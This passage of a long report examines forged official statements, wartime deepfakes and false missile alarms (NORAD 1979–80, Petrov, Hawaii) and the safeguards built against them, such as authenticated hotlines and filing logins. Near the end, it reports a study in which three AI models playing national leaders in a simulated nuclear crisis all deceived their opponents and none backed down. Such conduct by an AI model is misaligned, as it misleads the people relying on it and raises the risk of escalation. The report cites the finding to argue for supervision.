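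Israel could also deny the statement attributed to its former minister without breaking its policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. But governments often refuse to discuss their nuclear weapons, and Meyer points out that this secrecy makes false stories about them hard to deny. In August 2016, for example, official secrecy hindered a full denial of a false report that the United States had moved its nuclear bombs from Turkey to Romania.

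### Two deepfakes in wartime

A deepfake is a synthetic recording that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers posted one on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. It showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms, and the hackers put a matching message in the channel's on-screen ticker.

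The fake was poor, as Zelensky's head looked too large for his body and his voice was too deep. The Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release such a video, so many viewers were expecting it. Zelensky replied the same day with his own video, and nobody has reported a Ukrainian unit surrendering because of the forgery. A better fake might not have done much more, since soldiers normally get an order to surrender from their own commanders and would have asked them about it.

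A forged video of a Pakistani general deceived more people in May 2025. India had struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May after a terrorist attack in Pahalgam killed 26 people. The next day, a video circulated in which Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the spokesman of Pakistan's armed forces, appeared to confirm with regret the loss of two JF-17 fighters. Somebody had added a new voice track to footage of his press conference of 27 December 2024. The journalists in the room wore the same clothes and sat in the same order in both videos.

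Several Indian news organisations reported as fact that Pakistan had admitted losing two fighter jets, based on a deepfake video. The fact-checking site Alt News found that News18 Bangla had broadcast part of the clip and that the Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal had published articles about it. The Times of India later rewrote its headline and text, and the others took their reports down. Chatterjee reported on 9 May, in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, that Hany Farid, a forensic expert at the University of California, Berkeley, had confirmed that the voice was AI-generated and that the lips did not match it.

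An enemy's confession is persuasive because people seldom admit to losses they haven't suffered. The forged statement also told Indian readers what many of them hoped to hear. The Indian government might have overestimated how well the fighting was going if it had believed the statement, but no evidence suggests that it did. India and Pakistan were already firing missiles and drones at each other, and they agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

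### False orders to families and civilians

Forgers have also targeted people who would have to act quickly on an official order. In September 2017, American military families and civilian staff in South Korea received fake text and Facebook messages telling them to evacuate. Two days earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that the United States might have to "totally destroy" North Korea. Nobody is known to have left after receiving the messages. The American command in South Korea said that day that it had sent no such order and asked people to confirm any evacuation notice with their own unit.

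If many families had gone to the airport, North Korea could have seen their departure as preparation for a strike, because a government that expects to be attacked watches for the other side moving its civilians out of range.

In January 2020, days after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Americans received fake text messages saying that the army had drafted them and that they would leave for Iran. The United States had no draft, and only Congress could bring one back. The army's recruiting command reported multiple calls and emails from worried recipients.

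False instructions about shelters could do more direct harm. In June 2025, during Israel's war with Iran, Israelis received texts from "OREFAlert", a sender imitating the Home Front Command, the military body that tells civilians when to take cover. The messages told people to stay out of bomb shelters because of possible terrorist attacks inside, according to The Jerusalem Post. Another false message said that fuel supplies would stop for 24 hours. Israeli officials quickly identified the messages as fake and blamed Iranian or pro-Iranian groups. However, a person may have only a minute or two to decide what to do when a missile is on its way. It is not known whether anybody stayed outside.

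In March 2026, some Israelis running from an Iranian missile strike received a text with a link that supposedly led to information about shelters but installed spyware. Klepper (2026), in *There are a lot more attacks happening that aren’t being reported*, quotes Gil Messing of the security firm Check Point, who called the synchronisation "a first". ynet's *'Netanyahu is dead' and ‘shelter app’* reports that some of the false Home Front Command messages that month arrived inside existing message threads. The Home Front Command never sends links to apps by text.

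### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. By 28 August, the company NewsGuard had counted 151 false claims about the war, which had drawn hundreds of millions of views, according to *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, 2026). Most were not forged official messages. The number of views is also weak evidence of what governments and armed forces did, and little has been documented about that.

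On the first morning, hackers used BadeSaba, a popular and trusted Iranian prayer app, to send its users the message "Help has arrived!" and then to call on soldiers to lay down their weapons in return for amnesty. *Information warfare in Iran* (Olejnik, 2026) reports that the notifications arrived over half an hour from 9.52 a.m. in Tehran. The next day, the hackers used the app to send surrender instructions to the rank and file of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), according to Fortune (2026). They apparently did not pretend that the order came from Iran's own commanders. Estimates of the app's reach range from more than 5 million downloads to 37 million installations, and no one has documented a soldier who deserted because of the messages.

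Hackers also replaced text on several Iranian news sites with claims that the security forces had suffered a crippling blow. The state news agency, IRNA, was among the outlets they hacked or knocked offline. Olejnik cautions that some reports of these attacks may be propaganda.

Iran's armed forces repeatedly claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. The statements were genuine but false, and social media users illustrated them with AI-made or old footage. US Central Command denied a strike on 1 March in a post quoted by Lead Stories (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026) reports that Trump said two weeks later that he had seen the ship apparently "burning down" and had called a general, who told him that nobody had fired a bullet at it.

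This account rests on Trump's word, and it is unclear when he made the call. If it is accurate, a fake reached the commander-in-chief without passing through anyone who could have checked it, and one question to someone with independent knowledge exposed it. No resulting military action has been reported.

In April, with hundreds of ships stranded in the Gulf, unknown senders posing as Iranian authorities offered shipping companies safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz in return for cryptocurrency. The offer was plausible because Tehran had proposed charging tolls. On 18 April Iran briefly opened the strait, and at least two ships that tried to pass reported that Iranian boats had shot at them. MARISKS, a Greek risk-management firm, believed that at least one ship hit by gunfire had fallen for the fraud (Souliotis and Maltezou, 2026, *Scam Messages Target Ships with Fake Hormuz Transit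 Offers*).

This is the only case here in which a forgery may have led a ship into gunfire, but the evidence is weak. Reuters could not verify the link, MARISKS did not name the ship, and the captain might have sailed that day anyway because Iran had said the strait was open.

On the morning of 5 August, an anonymous X account in India claimed that Ahmad Vahidi, the IRGC's commander, had said Iran would "continue working on" nuclear weapons as long as the United States and Israel had them (quoted in Dwivedi, 2026, *How A Fake Iran Nuclear Claim Travelled From India To Netanyahu*). No Iranian speech, video or news report contained the statement.

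A second Indian account repeated the quote about two hours later. It then reached Mossad Commentary, a prominent account with no known connection to Israel's intelligence agency, and the English-language account of Israel's Channel 14, which called it the first admission of its kind. Less than three hours after that, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told an audience in Jerusalem that "we heard today" the IRGC's commander declare that he intended to keep developing nuclear weapons. The American ambassador to the UN reposted the claim, and Fox News discussed it on air, according to Stephen N R's *From India to Israel to US*.

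Laurence Norman of the *Wall Street Journal* asked where else the quote had been reported. The ambassador's post disappeared, and Fox News told viewers that the quote was "unverified and inaccurate". By then, Senator Rick Scott had cited it as proof that Trump "was right to take action" against Iran. ynet's *How a fake Iranian nuclear quote reached Netanyahu* reports that Netanyahu's office responded to questions by standing by his view that Iran wants nuclear weapons, but did not explain how the quote had entered his speech. Some Israeli officials suspected a deliberate influence campaign, but nobody has shown who began it or why. The war was already in its sixth month, and no military decision is known to have depended on the quote.

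Leaders can also call real statements fake. On 7 April, within two hours of announcing a ceasefire, Trump called an Iranian statement published by CNN "a FRAUD" from a fake news site in Nigeria. The statement, in the name of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, claimed victory and said the United States had accepted Iran's ten-point plan. *Fact-checking Trump* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that a CNN correspondent asked Iran's foreign ministry for the text and received an identical document. The ceasefire held for at least the next few days, but Trump had dismissed his adversary's terms as a forgery when each side most needed to know what the other thought it had agreed to.

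The same month had begun with little agreement on what was real. Cai (2026) reports in *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* that in March Trump said Iran's "kamikaze boats" did not exist, although Reuters had verified footage of explosive-laden boats appearing to attack two tankers. Iranian state media had labelled genuine war footage as fake. Rigot (2026) argues in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that AI lets every side cast lasting doubt on documented facts.

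Detecting AI in a recording does not show whether the statement is official. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) pointed to unnatural lip movements in a forged video of Iran's new supreme leader giving his first speech. But during Israel's war with Iran, Prime Minister Netanyahu's own account posted a video in which he urged Iranians, in Farsi, to overthrow their government. He does not speak Farsi, and the voice was AI-generated, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. A voice detector would have flagged both recordings, even though the second was an official message.

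### When a forgery is dangerous

| Case | Who believed it | What they did | How long it lasted | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan and Israel, 2016 | Pakistan's defence minister | Posted a nuclear warning | About a day | None |
| Qatar, 2017 | Disputed | Four states broke off relations | Until January 2021 | None |
| South Korea, 2017 | Unknown | No known departures | Same day | None |
| Zelensky deepfake, 2022 | No known soldiers | No known surrenders | Same day | War under way; no known effect |
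| Chaudhry deepfake, 2025 | Several Indian news outlets | Published it, then withdrew or changed it | About a day | Fighting under way; no known effect |
| False shelter orders, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Quickly exposed | War under way; no known effect |
| Carrier footage, 2026 | Trump, briefly | Called a general | Apparently one phone call | War under way; no known effect |
| Hormuz clearance, 2026 | Possibly one ship's operator | Possibly sailed | Unknown | Iranian gunfire; link unverified |
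| Vahidi quote, 2026 | Apparently Netanyahu or his staff | Cited it in a speech | Several days | War under way; no known effect |

Hostility between two states makes a forgery believable and weakens any denial. Pakistanis could believe that Israel would threaten them, and Israelis had heard for decades that Iran wanted a bomb. But hostility alone did little damage in 2016, because neither government had anything to gain from the quarrel once it knew the truth.

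A false statement matters more when a leader reads it directly, because an ordinary official might have caught it on the way. Asif and Trump both saw false statements that had not been caught. Asif publicly issued a nuclear warning before checking, while Trump, by his own account, phoned to check before reacting, and the

episode became only an embarrassing anecdote. In a real standoff, a leader might feel there was no time to check, or might have nobody on the other side to call.

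Qatar's crisis lasted far longer than any other because powerful governments gained from rejecting the denial. Traders who spot a false report can profit by correcting the price, but nothing similar corrects a dispute between states. A Saudi or Emirati official who knew the emir's statement was forged could expect no reward for saying so, and his government would have lost its public reason for a boycott it wanted. One case cannot show how often this happens, and forgeries that deceived a government in secret would not appear in a list like this. A faster denial would probably have changed little, since Qatar's took 45 minutes, which is quicker than most companies manage.

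## How armed forces check alarms and orders

Armed forces check alarms and orders before they act on them. In 2016 a forged news story led Pakistan's defence minister to tweet a nuclear warning, but he could not have moved a missile that way. False information could reach a military decision as a forged order sent down the chain of command, a false warning from radars or satellites, or public information that changes what leaders believe about an enemy. The checks on orders and sensors are strong, but there are no comparable checks on public information that a president sees on a phone.

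### Orders that carry proof

An American president who wanted to use nuclear weapons would have to identify himself to the Pentagon with a code. The order would go out as an encrypted message, and the launch crews would compare codes in it with codes they already held. According to a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank, strong cryptography keeps such messages secret and prevents anyone from altering them unnoticed. A perfect imitation of the president's voice would achieve little because the crews don't rely on the voice, whereas in the company frauds it was often the only proof the employee had.

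The codes show who gave an order but not whether that person had good reason to give it. Erin Dumbacher (2025), a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* that American law lets the president order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone. A forger who deceived the president into ordering a strike would not need the codes, because the president would use them to give the order.

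Alarms have sometimes had much weaker protection than orders. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, a bear set off an intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, and the alert spread to other bases. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm announcing the start of a war sounded instead. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which takes the story from a book by the political scientist Scott Sagan, says an officer recognised the mistake before nuclear-armed fighters took off. The pilots could not have told from the alarm itself who had set it off or why.

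### Two kinds of sensor

Hart and Goldwater's Senate report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), is still the best public description of how the United States checks a missile warning. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and minutes later ground radars should pick up the missile itself. Sunlight might resemble a missile's engine in satellite data, but it doesn't produce a moving object on radar.

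Requiring both kinds of evidence makes a false alarm far less likely if the errors are independent. If the satellites and the radars each falsely showed an attack once a year, at a random moment, for ten minutes, the two errors would overlap about once in 26,000 years. But a single fault in a computer that combines the two readings could make both appear to show an attack. The satellites and some of the radars therefore also sent their data directly to the main command posts, which could compare it with the processed version from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters that assesses warnings.

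Officers discussed a doubtful reading in up to three conferences, each with more senior people than the last. The first, a missile display conference, brought together the duty officers at the command posts. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third, a missile attack conference, would have included the president.

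From January 1979 to June 1980, the duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four incidents led to a threat assessment conference, including a burnt-out rocket falling from orbit and a Soviet training launch. As of October 1980, nobody had ever called a missile attack conference. According to a White House memo about a Soviet test, held by the National Security Archive, a threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

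### NORAD's false attacks

The other two conferences, in November 1979 and June 1980, concerned false attack warnings from NORAD's equipment. These false alarms and the later ones in the Soviet Union and Hawaii were not forgeries, but they show how officers behave when they receive false information from a source they trust.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. Technicians were testing a computer with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that they could not reproduce the fault. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the usual story, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion.

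This was in effect an unannounced test of the people watching the screens, using realistic false data. Within a minute, officials at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. The officers declared the attack false in less than six minutes, according to a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

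By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert, but Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown's memo is better evidence because he wrote it within days and had access to the records, although he had reason to reassure the president.

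The alarm of 3 June 1980 was more like a forged message. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The sensors and NORAD's staff were right, but the other posts received a false warning in NORAD's name, and NORAD could not see what it was sending them.

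At about 2.26 a.m. SAC's screen showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Internet Wire failed to make this kind of check with Emulex. SAC still sent its bomber crews to their planes to start the engines. Officers at all the command posts soon concluded that the warning was false, because the sensors showed nothing and the numbers on the screens made no sense as an attack and differed between posts.

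One of the checks then caused an alarming movement of its own. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Following standard procedure, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

This may also have been the night when Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, learned by telephone that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. He was a minute from calling the president when his aide called back to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date seems more likely because that alarm came shortly before 3 a.m. and the faulty chip would have produced a number made of twos and zeros. But the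 best-known account, by the former CIA director Robert Gates, also mentions exercise tapes, so he may have merged the two incidents.

NORAD changed the format of its test message and added a screen showing what it sent to other posts. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer was told to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. Engineers also added a check code to reveal transmission errors, such as those caused by a faulty chip. But a forger could calculate a matching code for a false message. Preventing this requires a secret key, like the one used to create a digital signature.

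Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had recognised that the data were false. But they noticed "an air of confusion" afterwards and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. Sagan argued, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that the outcome might have been worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Soviet officers might also have seen American planes taking off and raised their own alert. When reporters asked about such a chain reaction, a defence official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

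### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, say that retaliation would otherwise have been "almost certain". Dumbacher also credits Petrov alone with preventing a possible disaster.

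The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), a research website on Russia's arsenal, gives reasons to doubt that Petrov prevented a war. At least three more levels of command would have assessed the warning, and some of them would certainly have recognised it as false. Even if they had not, the General Staff could at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the system for a launch order. No missiles would have been launched until sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Petrov did stop a false report from going further up the chain of command at a very tense time, only weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that controllers mistook for an American spy plane.

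Chatham House, the London research institute, estimates that there were 8 to 15 minutes to check the warning. Readings from other satellites in the same system matched the first, and cloud kept Petrov's staff from checking visually for a launch. He later put the odds that the warning was real at "50/50". He doubted it because no radar had confirmed it, because the system was new and unreliable, and because he thought a real first strike would involve many more than five missiles from one base. The false alarm was caused by sunlight reaching the satellite's sensors.

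A forger could have made the attack look more plausible by showing hundreds of missiles instead of five, but would have found it much harder to make them appear on radar screens as well.

### Hawaii's 38 minutes

The false alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 went to the public, and no military decision depended on it, but it shows what happens without the checks that NORAD had. Staff at the state's emergency agency ran a drill using a recording that contained both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill." The supervisor coming on shift thought the night shift would run the drill, so nobody supervised it. One employee believed the attack was real and sent the alert at 8.07 a.m.

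In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) testified for the Federal Communications Commission, the American communications regulator, that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert, since nobody else had made the sender's mistake. Broadcasters and phone companies passed the alert on within seconds, and the system did not allow them to question it.

The agency told the governor at 8.09 that the alert was false, but it did not post a denial on social media until 8.20. The governor repeated the denial at 8.24, 15 minutes after he was told, and blamed the delay on not knowing his Twitter password, according to MPR News (2018). The correction did not reach phones and televisions through the alert system until 8.45, 38 minutes after the false warning. The agency's checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert.

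| False alarm | Cause | What exposed it | Time | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | Test software on the live display | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Under 6 minutes | Launched ten fighters and the president's command plane |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | Faulty chip | Call to NORAD, sensor data and inconsistent numbers | Minutes | Started bomber engines; one command plane took off |
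| Soviet Union, September 1983 | Sunlight on satellite sensors | No radar confirmation and too few missiles | 8 to 15 minutes available | Petrov reported a false alarm |
| Hawaii, January 2018 | Employee mistook a drill for an attack | Colleagues knew it was a drill | 2 minutes to tell the governor, 38 to correct the alert | Many residents panicked |

### Dumbacher's warning about deepfakes

Dumbacher argues that AI could bring back the danger of 1983 in a worse form. The United States and Russia can launch missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land, so a leader may have only minutes to decide. American officials check a warning against satellite data, but also against foreign leaders' recent statements, news reports and social media, where a deepfake could mislead them. A deepfake could also reach the president directly on his phone. It might make a Russian missile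 test look like the start of an attack.

She also worries about AI inside the warning system. Nobody has attacked with nuclear weapons since 1945, so engineers would have to train such a program on missile tests and invented data. The program might report an attack that wasn't happening, and officers who didn't understand how it worked might trust it anyway. She wants people to keep reporting incoming missiles and confirming launches, with only partial automation.

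One argument against this risk is that nuclear command systems do not act on social media. A fake video cannot produce the heat of a missile engine or a track on a radar, and in 1979 the absence of both exposed a false alarm within minutes. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems, though he expected it to enter neighbouring systems. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces were racing to add AI tools to nuclear command as well, to process information faster.

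Even when a launch decision depends on sensors, a fake can change how officials interpret an ambiguous reading. Suppose a reading is 100 times as likely during a real attack as at other times. If an official thinks the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, the reading raises it to about 0.1 percent. If a forged speech has already convinced him that the chance is 1 in 100, the same reading raises it to about 50 percent. If radars that would miss a real attack only one time in 100 then show nothing, the chance drops back to about 1 percent. The radar check therefore undoes most of the forgery's effect, but only if the official waits for it.

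The reply also covers only the use of nuclear weapons in response to a warning. A president may order a first strike, and governments move troops and ships on much weaker evidence than readings from two kinds of sensor. Nazir and Imtiaz report that during the fighting of May 2025, fabricated audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated alongside fake satellite pictures of destroyed airfields. They argue that such a forgery need not convince anyone if it creates enough doubt to make caution look weak. No one is known to have changed a military decision because of the audio.

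### False ship positions and AI summaries

Analysts also use public data from machines, and people can falsify that too. Most large ships carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transmitter, which broadcasts the ship's name, position and course so that others can avoid it, but the system does not verify this information.

In June 2021, false AIS tracks showed a British destroyer, HMS Defender, and a Dutch frigate, Evertsen, leaving Odesa in Ukraine and approaching Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. Live webcams showed both ships still moored in Odesa. The Russian navy was unlikely to be fooled, because it could check with its own radar. But a politician or journalist who saw only the map might have believed that NATO was provoking Russia. Four days later Defender did sail close to Crimea, and Russia said it had fired warning shots. Anyone who later relied on the AIS record could have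 confused the false voyage with the real one.

An AI summary can hide where information came from. Shanahan, a retired American general, thinks language models outside the nuclear system are a more immediate risk than AI in the launch process. A model might summarise news for an analyst, whose assessment feeds into another assessment, and so on until one reaches a president who doesn't know AI was involved. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and many ordinary military networks feed into them.

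A forged statement repeated by ten outlets might appear in a poor summary as "widely reported". The AI trading agents in Wang and Saxena's tests made a similar mistake when three analysts had read the same forgery. Shanahan would require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Dumbacher notes that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, already labels reports that contain machine-generated content. A label helps only if it leads readers back to the original source, since people can copy false reports too.

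In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not cover the information those humans would receive beforehand. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic*, argues for improving institutional rather than digital safeguards against deepfakes. This fits what happened in 1980, when officers phoned NORAD and compared its warning with sensor data.

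Early in 2026, researchers gave the AI models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash the roles of national leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis, with intelligence reports and a list of ways to escalate. Nazir and Imtiaz report that all three models deceived their opponents and that none chose to back down under acute pressure. These results are a reason not to let such models advise leaders unsupervised. But the simulation didn't test how human officials respond to forged reports, and a model in a game does not face the consequences that frightened Petrov. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are better evidence of how officials respond, although the officers involved were trained to interpret missile data and a president usually is not.

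### The cost of waiting

Traders and armed forces both have to weigh the harm of waiting against the harm of acting on a false message. A trader can sell before checking because he can buy the shares back, but nobody can recall a missile, so armed forces have much more reason to check first.

Starting a bomber's engines does little harm if the warning is false and may save the plane if it is true. If losing the plane would be 100 times as bad as a needless alert, a commander should start the engines whenever the chance of an attack seems higher than about 1 percent. SAC's decision to start its bombers' engines in June 1980 was therefore reasonable, even though the warning was probably false. Launching missiles in error would start a nuclear war. If that would be 20 times as bad as the losses from waiting, a leader should be at least 95 percent sure that the attack is real before launching.

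The risk of waiting depends on how many weapons would survive an attack. The United States has submarines that could retaliate later, and Dumbacher concludes that it should put accuracy before speed. She suggests giving intelligence officers a set period to check information, or requiring the president to consult congressional leaders before a first strike. In 1979, William Odom, the White House aide who had forwarded Brown's memo, wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to justify launching quickly, and that American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos" anyway (National Security Archive, 2019).

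The argument is weaker for a country with only a few missiles that an enemy could destroy in one strike. It would also be weaker for the United States if AI made submarines easy to find, which Shanahan considers one of the most destabilising possibilities. Even early steps that seem harmless carry a risk, because the other side may see bombers preparing and ready its own weapons.

Nazir and Imtiaz favour a "default-to-delay" rule, under which a strange reading would slow the system down instead of speeding up the alert. This would have worked well in every false alarm described here. But an attacker who knew of the rule could feed in strange readings just before a real attack, a problem close to the one that troubled Hart and Goldwater. The delay would have to apply to irreversible acts and leave commanders free to protect their forces.

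### Direct lines between capitals

The quickest way to check a threatening statement may be to ask the government that supposedly made it. In 1962 American officials had to interpret contradictory letters from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and the following year Washington and Moscow set up a direct line. The Stanley Center (2020) warns that slow or unclear messages could be disastrous when events seem to be slipping out of control.

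A hoaxer can impersonate an official over an ordinary telephone. On 28 November 2008, during the terrorist attack on Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, phoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. Dawn reported that Pakistan put its air force on high alert for about a day. The American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, called the real Mukherjee, who said he had made no such call. Pakistani officials insisted that the caller ID showed a number belonging to India's foreign ministry, but callers can falsify caller ID. A voice clone would make such a call more convincing today.

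CATALINK, a proposed crisis line for all nuclear-armed states, would make such a call much harder to fake. Leaders would send text messages from a simple device called the Puck. Before two governments could communicate, their representatives would have to meet and exchange secret keys. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*, each state would build its own device from a public design, using parts from suppliers it trusted. Messages could travel over a network of radio links if ordinary communications failed. The system would be separate from those that control weapons.

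An impostor who could imitate a leader's voice would still need the government's key, and a text message has no voice to imitate. But the keys could show only that a message came from the right government, not that it was honest. In 2017, Qatar's neighbours knew that its denial came from its government and rejected it anyway. CATALINK might also be too slow, since it would deliver texts "in minutes" and Petrov had at most 15 minutes.

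Analysts disagree about how much a new hotline would add. The Institute for Security and Technology's *To the Point of Failure* (2022) says that hotlines between leaders have reduced nuclear risk in the past, but the institute itself runs CATALINK. *Call me maybe*, a review from Founders Pledge, which advises donors on where to give, found little empirical evidence that hotlines work and noted that the most important pairs of rivals already have them. CATALINK's supporters answer that some pairs still have no hotline and that no existing one connects several nuclear states at once.

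Dumbacher says there is no hotline between Washington and Beijing, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (2022) says the two presidents agreed to create one in 1997. They seem never to have used it, according to the *Atlas*, even after NATO accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. There is also a line between defence officials. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* reports that nobody in Beijing answered when the American defence secretary called on it after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

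Better encryption would not have made China answer, but CATALINK's technical design does address impersonation and damaged networks, both of which may matter more as voice cloning improves. It also costs little compared with a mistaken war. However, *The CATALINK Brief* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) says the system needs the support of most nuclear-armed states, and ideally all of them, and the governments paying for it, Switzerland and Germany, have no nuclear weapons. Founders Pledge recommends first finding out why China does not pick up during a crisis.

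## Proving who sent a message

Two governments can exchange secret keys in person before a crisis, as CATALINK would require, but the millions of people who read a regulator's post or a company's press release can't. They depend on the login that protects the account, on checks by whoever runs the channel and, increasingly, on signed records attached to the message. These methods can show who sent a message, but not whether the sender was right. In March 2026 a post on a genuine American government account sent oil prices tumbling, and these methods would have confirmed only that the post came from that account.

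### Securing the account

*Social Media Account Protection* (2021), a guide from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, compares the second proofs of identity an organisation can add to a password. A code sent by text message or email is the weakest, because a thief can get it through a SIM swap or phishing. An authenticator app generates the code on the user's own device, often every 30 seconds, so a thief can't get it by stealing the phone number. But the user can still type that code into a false login page.

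A physical security key completes a login only on the correct website. If Twitter had offered such keys in 2013 and the AP had used one, the intruders could not have logged in with a phished password alone.

A strong login achieves little if the password can be reset through a weaker route, as the SEC discovered in 2024. An email account that can reset the password therefore needs as much protection as the social media account itself. Attackers can also get in through programs that post on an organisation's behalf. These programs hold access tokens, and CISA warns that a thief with a token may not need the username or password.

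*Using social media securely*, the Central Digital and Data Office's guidance for British public bodies, also recommends apps over text messages. It says that the recovery contact should belong to a role rather than one employee, and that staff should know in advance whom to call at the platform if they lose control of an account.

The British guidance also requires a formal process that sets who may draft, review and approve a post. Staff should normally publish through a management tool that records who did what, and should then check that the published text matches the approved version. These measures protect mainly against mistakes and rogue employees. An intruder who logs in to the platform directly bypasses approval, unless the organisation has made the tool the only way to post.

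When somebody hijacked the SEC's account, American agencies had no clear obligation to use multi-factor authentication on social media. Reporters for CyberScoop's *A tangled mess* asked 24 large agencies and several former officials whether federal rules required it, and nobody could give a definite answer. Grant Schneider, a former federal chief information security officer, doubted that the government's cybersecurity law covered platforms that agencies don't run. The Labor Department had begun requiring multi-factor authentication only the year before. The Energy Department said its account already used it.

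None of these measures stops a lookalike account, because it belongs to the forger. An official list of genuine accounts can help. The American government's *Social Media Cyber-Vandalism Toolkit* tells agencies to enter their accounts in the U.S. Digital Registry, which Facebook and Google have used to verify accounts. But a reader with seconds to decide is unlikely to check a registry, so the list is more useful to platforms.

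### The SEC's new filing login

Until 2025, each company or investor that filed documents on EDGAR had one set of access codes, which several people might share. According to the SEC's *Final Rule and Form Amendments* (2024), the system had no multi-factor authentication. *EDGAR Next*, a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that anyone with a filer's password and confirmation code could submit documents in the filer's name.

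The SEC has required filers to use a new system, EDGAR Next, since 15 September 2025. Each person logs in under their own name through Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, with a second proof of identity. Most filers must appoint at least two administrators, who confirm once a year that everyone listed on the account still has permission to act for the filer. To appoint an outsider as administrator, such as an employee of a filing agent, a company must provide a notarised power of attorney, according to the SEC's *EDGAR Filer Access and Account Management* (2024).

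These changes make it much harder to hijack a real company's filing account, and they attach a person's login to every document. But under the SEC's *EDGAR Filer Access and Account Management* (2025), any administrator or authorised user can submit a document without a second person's approval, so one stolen login may still be enough. Requiring a second person to approve the rare filings that can move a price, such as takeover bids, would fix this while adding little work for everyone else.

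The new login would not necessarily have stopped the false bid for Avon either. The forger obtained an account for an invented firm rather than breaking into an existing one, and SEC staff still have to decide whether each new applicant is genuine.

### Checks by news services

Britain regulates the services that publish listed companies' official announcements. Under the FCA's *DTR 8.4 Continuing obligations*, an approved service must have "certainty" about who is submitting an announcement, whether that person has authority to speak for the company, and which company it is. The service must provide a secure way to submit announcements and keep its validation records for three years. If it learns of a security breach, it must tell the FCA immediately.

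Internet Wire would have broken this rule in 2000, because its only evidence that Emulex had authorised the release came from the forger. GlobeNewswire would have broken it in 2021 by accepting a lookalike web domain as Walmart's.

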